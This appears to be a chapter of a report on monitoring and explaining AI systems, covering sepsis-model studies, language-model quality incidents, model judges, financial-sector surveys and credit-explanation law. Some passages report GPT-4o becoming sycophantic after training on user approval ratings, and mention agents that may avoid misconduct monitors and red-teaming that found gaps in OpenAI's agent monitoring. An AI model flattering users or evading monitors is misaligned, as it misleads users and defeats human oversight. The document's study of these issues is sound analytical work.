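PSI = (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

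By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift.

The index can rise with no loss of performance. If the system detects 80 percent of infections in both age groups, it will detect 80 percent overall whatever the mix of ages. The index can also stay at zero while the system gets much worse. Suppose the age groups remain at 50/50, with 250 infections in each, but a new strain causes milder symptoms in older patients. The system still detects 200 infections among the young but only 150 among the old. Its detection rate has fallen to 70 percent, as in the earlier example, but the PSI for age is 0. An index for temperature or another symptom might reveal this concept drift, if the hospital calculated one.

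A system's outputs can also drift visibly. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, sepsis alerts jumped at the 24 hospitals when the pandemic began. Such a jump might come from more sepsis or from a different illness that resembles it, and hospitals need labels to tell which.

An early event can sometimes substitute for a late label. The lender from earlier sections could count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments, which it would know within months. This doesn't help with the applicants it refused. To learn about such applicants, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of them and see how many repay, which costs money and may be hard to defend to a regulator.

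### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Labels can mislead even when they arrive on time, because people act on predictions. For example, a warning system might monitor 10,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody had acted | What the records show |
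|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 67% |
| Alerts that were right | 40% | 20% |

The system has kept 40 people from getting worse, but its alerts for them now count as false alarms because the predicted decline didn't happen. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts made treatment 16 percentage points more likely, the measured detection rate was wrong by about 40 percent of its true value and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65 percent, although the model hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working well.

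One remedy is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure performance on them, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors depend on the alerts. Another is to track how many patients deteriorate, but that number also depends on the season, how far doctors trust the system and how well the treatment works.

Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation instead. Let E be the change in the share of all patients who deteriorate because of the system. Then

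true share of correct alerts = observed share − E / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, E is −40/10,000, or −0.004, and the system flags 2 percent of patients. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.004/0.02 = 0.40, which is correct. Estimating E in a real hospital requires knowing how well the treatment works and assuming that treated and untreated patients don't differ in any unrecorded way. No one can test that assumption. The method also works only for systems that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet cover tools that calculate a new score every few minutes.

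### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented tool of that kind is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients. The first version, released in 2018, was a scorecard-like form of logistic regression that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) contrasts this result with the developer's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, so about 12 percent of the flagged stays were true cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not already received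 timely antibiotics.

In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to cast a wide net, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the model. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more than the two-thirds of cases the model already missed, and the AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model flagged 38 stays for each of them.

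The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes, and Andrew Wong, who led the study, told MedCity News that the model had therefore learned to predict which patients would be billed for sepsis. One of the researchers accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, and attributes the difference to how each side defines the onset of sepsis.

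A later study at the same hospital points to a possible cause. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers evaluated the model's predictions for 77,000 patients, excluding more of the late ones each time. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics, and by that stage even an accurate alert is nearly useless.

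This bears on the argument for models that need no separate explanation. Epic said that administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs, so its customers could inspect it and, in principle, understand it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. A reader of the formula could have noticed that input and worried about it. But the formula couldn't show how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from late information, because that depended on when doctors at a given hospital ordered tests. The first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital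 factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports one at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham.

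| Where | Version | What differed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | – | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 | 1 | All predictions; before sepsis; before a blood culture order | 0.87; 0.62; 0.53 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | The health system | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | The health system | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Tufts, 2026 | 2 | Scored by hospital stay; by prediction; by prediction with repeat alerts muted | 0.86; 0.62; 0.53 |
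| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2 | Three standard definitions of sepsis | 0.85; 0.89; 0.94 |

The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems, and it still performed fairly well when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis (0.80 to 0.90). But it raises many false alarms. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals also can't copy one another's alert thresholds, since the score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

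The Tufts figures show how much a model's measured performance can depend on the choice of metric. Tuttle and colleagues scored each whole stay by the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, its highest score over the entire stay. This is the usual approach, and it makes the model look better. A false alarm on Monday doesn't count against the model if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly (the median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves little time for false alarms. When the researchers instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The hourly figures are probably closer to what nurses experience.

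Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff receive fewer of them. Muting made the results even worse, because an early false alarm could mute a later true one. But Tufts used the model without retraining it on local patients. At the other hospitals, which had retrained it, the AUROC for single predictions was mostly between 0.75 and 0.86.

Alerts may have made the second version look better than it is. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps create the label that makes it count as correct, which is the opposite of the bias that Ansari and colleagues simulated. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new model arrived, so the effect was probably small. Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoided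 the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians.

The silent run at Mass General Brigham is a good example of monitoring a sepsis model before anyone relies on it. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for about six months and found no drift. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. The model may therefore still rely partly on doctors' own suspicions.

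### Language-model services that got worse

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models.

| Fault | What users got | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers to 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16 percent in the worst hour | From 5 August, with fixes from 4 September |
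| A wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault | Answers in which the most probable next word had sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August to 12 September |

The size of the first fault helps explain why internal tests missed it. On a 1,000-question test where the model normally gets 80 percent right, the standard error is 1.3 points. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. The actual loss was smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened.

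An average over all requests was also the wrong measure, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the harm fell repeatedly on the same people. About 30 percent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Other users noticed nothing, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Engineers couldn't read the bad conversations freely, because privacy rules restricted their access to those that users hadn't reported. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the problem much worse, and nobody immediately connected the change with the surge in complaints. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

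In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that there were warning signs before launch, as some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it.

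More labels would not have helped, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so it favored a model trained to win approval.

OpenAI finished rolling out the model on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the old version on Monday. Two or three days is fast, but many people could have used the model in that time, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million.

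Anthropic had a second episode in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of thinking the model did before answering, to stop long delays.
- On 26 March it tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then happened again on every turn.
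- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail.

Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs programs over many steps, and the second change shows a kind of failure that doesn't occur in single answers. As the agent worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it.

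The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3 percent drop on one test only after they removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. Users had been complaining since early March, and the last of the three changes was undone on 20 April.

### Agents and model judges

Tests like these are harder to build for agents because their tasks often lack one right answer. Engineers can check whether a program runs, but one program that runs may be much harder to maintain than another. For a research summary or a negotiation by email, someone has to read and judge the result. People can't read thousands of long transcripts a day, so companies have a second model grade them and pass the worrying ones to human reviewers.

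A model judge labels outputs immediately and at low cost, which removes the problem of small samples but adds the judge's own errors to the metric. If 5 percent of an agent's outputs are bad, and the judge flags 80 percent of bad outputs and 5 percent of good ones, the measured failure rate will be about 8.75 percent.

| | Outputs that are bad | Good outputs that the judge flags | All outputs flagged |
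|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 5% | 5% | 8.8% |
| The agent gets worse | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| The judge gets stricter | 5% | 9% | 12.6% |

The dashboard looks the same whether the agent has become twice as bad or the supplier has quietly updated the judge. Grading a million outputs wouldn't separate the two, because the difference has nothing to do with chance. What does separate them is a fixed set of old outputs that people have graded. If the judge now flags more of those, the judge has changed. The same set gives the judge's error rates, with which the owner can correct the total:

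share of bad outputs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the second row, the result is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10 percent. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at about the same rate on new outputs as on old ones, so people need to grade some new outputs every month.

The hint tests showed that a result can depend heavily on the choice of judge. The judge's version matters too. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic had two of its models review the code that contained the deletion bug. When given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

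Judges can also miss the same errors as the models they grade, particularly if both come from the same developer. If engineers train an agent to satisfy its judge, the judge's approval becomes weaker evidence of good performance, much as users' approval did for GPT-4o.

Monitoring for misconduct is harder than monitoring for quality, because an agent may have a reason to avoid detection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. Even when monitors use a model's internal activity, someone has to check the alarms against labelled cases.

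### When monitoring can replace an explanation

An owner who only has to decide whether to keep using a system can often do without an explanation. OpenAI rolled back its update before it knew what had gone wrong. Its published account of the cause, that several changes had together weakened the reward that limited sycophancy, is still labelled an early assessment. A hospital can measure the sepsis model on its own patients and switch it off if the results are poor. This works best when labels arrive soon, mistakes are easy to undo and an earlier version is available, as with the florist's spam filter.

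Repair often takes more than monitoring, which shows that performance fell but rarely shows why. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper cause, and removing it led to the compiler fault in the table above. The wrong explanation did more damage than having none, because without it the workaround would have stayed.

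When people did find out why a system performed poorly, they seldom looked inside a model. The Michigan researchers sorted predictions by time, and Anthropic's engineers undid changes one at a time. Both methods depended on records that many organizations don't keep, such as when each input was entered and which versions of the model, instructions and surrounding software produced each output. With such records, monitoring can narrow down where a fault lies, and for a broken product that may be enough explanation.

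Performance monitoring can't explain individual decisions. The refused loan applicant learns nothing about their own case from the lender's F1 score of 0.57. Accuracy checks would also miss the network's reliance on postcodes unless the lender compared results across the affected groups.

Performance monitoring also misses rare failures. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, a hospital that sees 10,000 cases a month will encounter it about once every ten months, too seldom to noticeably change any monthly rate. The hospital would have to look for the fault in advance, by testing unusual cases or examining how the model reaches its answers.

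## What surveys and legal cases show about explanation in practice

Few organizations publish records as detailed as the sepsis studies or Anthropic's postmortems. The main source on how the others explain and monitor their AI systems is surveys, in which organizations describe their own practices. Finance is well documented because regulators question the firms they supervise. The law is also unusually specific in finance, since American lenders and companies that score people in the European Union must give explanations to the customers they turn down.

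### What financial firms report

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two UK financial regulators, asked firms how they use AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms: 50 UK banks, 19 insurers, 18 international banks and 31 others. Three-quarters were already using AI.

| Firms' answers | Share |
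|---|---|
| Use at least one explanation method | 81% |
| Use feature importance, an overall ranking of a model's inputs | 72% |
| Use Shapley values | 64% |
| Monitor accuracy, recall or similar measures | 88% |
| Have "complete understanding" of their AI | 34% |
| Have only "partial understanding" of it | 46% |

The last two rows include firms that only planned to use AI. More than half of firms used three or more explanation methods. Many firms therefore had explanation methods but did not feel they fully understood their systems. The Bank attributes this lack of full understanding largely to models bought from suppliers.

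The 81 percent is a share of firms, not of models. Large international banks had a median of 49 uses of AI each, and a bank that ran SHAP on one of them would count the same as a bank that explained all 49. The figures also don't show who reads the explanations or whether anyone tests them for faithfulness. Firms answering their own regulator have a reason to sound in control. The Bank gives no response rate, so firms with little to report may not have replied.

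Most of these answers also concerned fairly old kinds of model. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, made up 32 percent of uses, and transformers, the design behind language models, only 10 percent. That has changed quickly. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes the next edition of the survey, published in October 2026, in which generative AI accounted for 56 percent of systems. The regulators received 196 responses, 105 of them complete. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support people's decisions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

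Among the same firms, 94 percent had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Writing a policy is much easier than labelling a set of cases every month. Monitoring has not necessarily declined since 2024, when 88 percent named accuracy measures, because the respondents and questions differed, and a firm can have a measure of accuracy without calculating it continuously.

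Suppliers provided 39 percent of the systems and 53 percent of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these bought systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 that relays a *Financial Times* report on the survey. I find these answers more credible than the 2024 figure for explanation methods because firms had little reason to invent such an admission.

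In a mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63 percent said they would consider a less transparent AI system that performed better (EconoTimes, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 2026). Eighteen percent said their bank had fully working governance processes for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey. Banks may not always face the trade-off in that question, since a readable model was about as accurate as a neural network on the two small lending and crime datasets described earlier.

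### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

European law requires organizations to give some explanation. The dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that found her not creditworthy enough.

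The customer, known in the case as CK, went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company sent her nothing further, and when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done enough.

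CK then sued the city, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed that she receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

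The Vienna court also wanted a check because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company may therefore have explained a score that had nothing to do with the refusal.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her data the company used. If the company had calculated one score for CK and another for the operator, it had to explain the difference. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

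Giving CK the algorithm isn't enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to express their point of view. The CJEU reasoned that people can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for them, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have met the duty by itself, and a lender could not meet it by sending a refused applicant its network's weights.

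For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept information on how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU gave this only as an example of what might be sufficient, so other forms of explanation remain possible.

The words "actually applied" require a rationale, in TS 6254's terms. The earlier letter citing the lender's 40 percent debt limit would very probably fail, because the network never applied that rule. A letter stating that a postcode figure of 7 would have changed the result would be much more likely to pass.

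CK still has no general right to verify the explanation herself. Under another part of the GDPR, she can check that the company's data about her are correct. If the company says a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much she receives. Austrian law normally denied access when it would reveal trade secrets, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A judge may therefore be the first outsider to compare an explanation with the model, and will probably need an expert to test whether they match.

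The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A lender might fall outside the rule if its officers genuinely reconsider every refusal, but probably not if they nearly always confirm the score.

### The American duty to give specific reasons

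US lenders have to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A letter saying that an applicant's debts were too high would not accurately describe how they affected the decision, even if the lender argued that it had "considered" them because its network received them as an input.

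Regulation B's sample form for refusing credit lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*. The CFPB's circular warned lenders not to rely solely on the unmodified checklist. If a network rejects an applicant for a reason that isn't on the form, ticking the closest box gives the applicant a wrong reason. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) describes one of the Bureau's examples, in which a lender lowers a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be too vague, and the lender would have to add details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods.

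The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so complex that lenders can't accurately identify their reasons for refusing someone credit. The Bureau said the law still required specific reasons, which is also the position in European law.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The Bureau's explicit statement that complexity is no defence is no longer official guidance, and some lenders may try to use complexity as a defence, but the duty to describe the factors "actually considered" would make it hard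 to sustain.

### From an attribution to a sentence in a letter

A lender with a neural network still has to get from a score to a sentence. Suppose the two-unit network refuses a new applicant whose repayments take 55 percent of income and whose postcode figure is 6. The score is

2 × (6 − 4) + 3 × (55 − 50) = 19

and the lender refuses anyone above 6. What an attribution gives depends on which reference applicant the engineers choose.

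| Method | Result | Sentence in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, reference with debts of 40 and a postcode figure of 5 (approved, score 2) | Debts +15, postcode +2 | "Your repayments take too much of your income" |
| Attribution, reference with debts of 60 and a postcode figure of 4 (refused, score 30) | Debts −15, postcode +4 | "Too many past borrowers in your postcode defaulted" |
| Counterfactual | With debts of 50, the score falls to 4 | "We would have approved the loan if repayments took 50 percent of your income" |

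Both attributions are arithmetically correct, but a letter based on the second would mislead the applicant. Even in a postcode where nobody had ever defaulted, this applicant would score 15 and the lender would refuse the loan. The debts were decisive, yet the second attribution counts them in the applicant's favour because the reference applicant owed even more.

A lender that uses attributions should therefore compare refused applicants with people it approved, preferably ones who only just passed. Before sending a refusal letter, it should change all the inputs the letter gives as reasons to values typical of approved applicants, and run the network again. If the network would still refuse the applicant, the letter omits a reason that mattered. This check takes one extra run per applicant and catches the error in the second row.

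*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, collects sample wordings for two kinds of explanation. One sample, suggested by insurance supervisors, attributes a customer's premium to driving history ("40% impact"), vehicle type (30 percent) and location (20 percent). A customer couldn't tell from this whether driving history had raised or lowered the premium, or compared with whom. Another sample says that a mortgage would have been approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15 percent lower. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this second kind may suit ordinary consumers better, and I agree, mostly because someone can test its claim.

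Counterfactuals, however, give the lender some choice over what to disclose. In a network with 200 features, many different changes might turn a refusal into an approval, and the lender could mention a higher income while leaving out the postcode. Such a letter would be true, but under the American rule it might omit a principal reason.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It puts some duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own network has both sets of duties.

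| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the standard doesn't ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Controls A.6.2.7 and A.8.2 | That the design itself makes outputs interpretable |
| Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan (Article 72) | Provider | Clause 9.1 and control A.6.2.6 | A plan for each system, since an organization can justify excluding the control |
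| Monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | Controls A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 | A minimum period for keeping logs |
| Explain individual decisions on request (Article 86) | Deployer | None | Any explanation at all |

ISO/IEC 42001 is thus a reasonable start on monitoring and documentation. A certified lender already has records to show a regulator and people responsible for both tasks. It would still have to compare its own choices with the Act's fixed requirements and develop its explanations from scratch.

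Article 86 fills a gap left by the GDPR, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender would therefore still have this duty if an officer signed each refusal. But "the main elements of the decision" is looser than the procedure "actually applied", so a lender could try to meet the duty with a justification, and courts will have to settle whether that is enough. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

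Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

### Why firms keep using the same techniques

The 2024 survey found that feature importance and Shapley values were by far the most popular techniques, although researchers had already published most of the counterexamples and failed tests described in earlier sections. Part of the reason is probably that people don't know about these results, but the techniques also have advantages for those who choose them.

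Attribution methods work with almost any model. A bank with 49 uses of AI can apply the same software to boosted trees, a neural network and a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface, and can put the results in the same chart. Interpretable models and probes of internal activity need separate work for each system. Attributions also take little computing time to estimate. If a credit model can score 2,000 people a second, an estimate that needs 2,000 runs takes one second per applicant.

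Developers use feature attributions to find faults in a model, whereas the letters use them to explain refusals to applicants. If the application number turns up as the third most important feature, an engineer will suspect a fault, remove the column, retrain the model and see what changes. A false lead wastes an afternoon. A refused applicant can't retrain the model to check the explanation, so the same error rate may be tolerable in development and unacceptable in a letter. If a survey records only whether a firm uses SHAP, its figure combines both uses.

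The techniques can also satisfy the wording of a rule. If a rule asks a firm to show how inputs contributed to an output, a bar chart of SHAP values appears to do so. Supervisors have encouraged this approach in guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize. It suggests that insurers could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", while recognizing the tools' limits. An insurer that installs SHAP can point to that passage. Showing that SHAP's explanations are faithful would take much more work, and an unfavourable result would reveal a problem that the insurer could otherwise have avoided knowing about.

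### What supervisors propose instead

Financial supervisors have started to acknowledge these limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five problems with the usual techniques: the explanations can be inaccurate, they can change drastically after small changes in the data, they may not generalize, there is no agreed measure of whether they are correct, and they can be plausible but misleading.

Supervisors' existing rules on model risk cover how banks develop, validate and monitor their models. Few mention explainability, but many imply it, for example by requiring independent validators to judge whether a model is conceptually sound. The rules are stricter for riskier models, and complexity counts as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF concludes that applying the rules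 strictly would effectively prohibit the most advanced AI.

Supervisors differ most over models that firms buy from suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates states in its guidance that a firm must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. If UK regulators adopted that rule, the three-quarters of firms that don't claim to understand their suppliers' systems in depth would struggle to comply. American guidance lets banks rely more on testing how a model's outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparing the model with others.

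Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mainly propose accepting less explainability where a model performs better, provided that the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards. According to CDBF, the required level of explainability would depend on how critical the use is, so an internal chatbot would need much less explanation than a system that affects customers.

For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests allowing complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or setting an output floor, which is a minimum percentage of the capital the standard method requires. If the standard method requires 100 million euros and the floor is 70 percent, a bank whose neural network calculates 50 million must still hold 70 million. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the network produced the lower figure, because the floor limits the damage if it is wrong.

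The IAIS guidance lists other substitutes for explanation. An insurer could choose a simpler model where the risks are high, or use a complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. It could also make sure the system fails safely, or passes the case to a person, in conditions the system can't handle reliably.

A UK industry group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA is taking a similar approach to language models. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one of the group's workshops defines explainability by outcomes, namely whether people understand how decisions are made and whether systems behave as intended. The workshop's case study relies on human review, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and documentation that an auditor can check. Members want firms to test the whole system as well as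 each model in it, because suppliers can update the parts independently. These are members' views, not official policy.

This is a sensible way to control a system that nobody can fully explain, but most of what is called "explainability" here is monitoring. Some of the safeguards are also weaker than they sound. Consortium members noted that human review may not be practical everywhere, and the trials described earlier found that people often accept an AI's wrong advice.

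These measures mainly protect banks, insurers and the financial system. An output floor doesn't help someone who was refused a loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing rules on model risk don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to its customers, and argue that they should, with simple explanations and a way to complain. Even if a supervisor tolerates an unexplained capital model, it can't waive an applicant's legal right to reasons. A lender that uses a deep network for credit decisions therefore has to be able to show, for each refusal, what would have changed the result.
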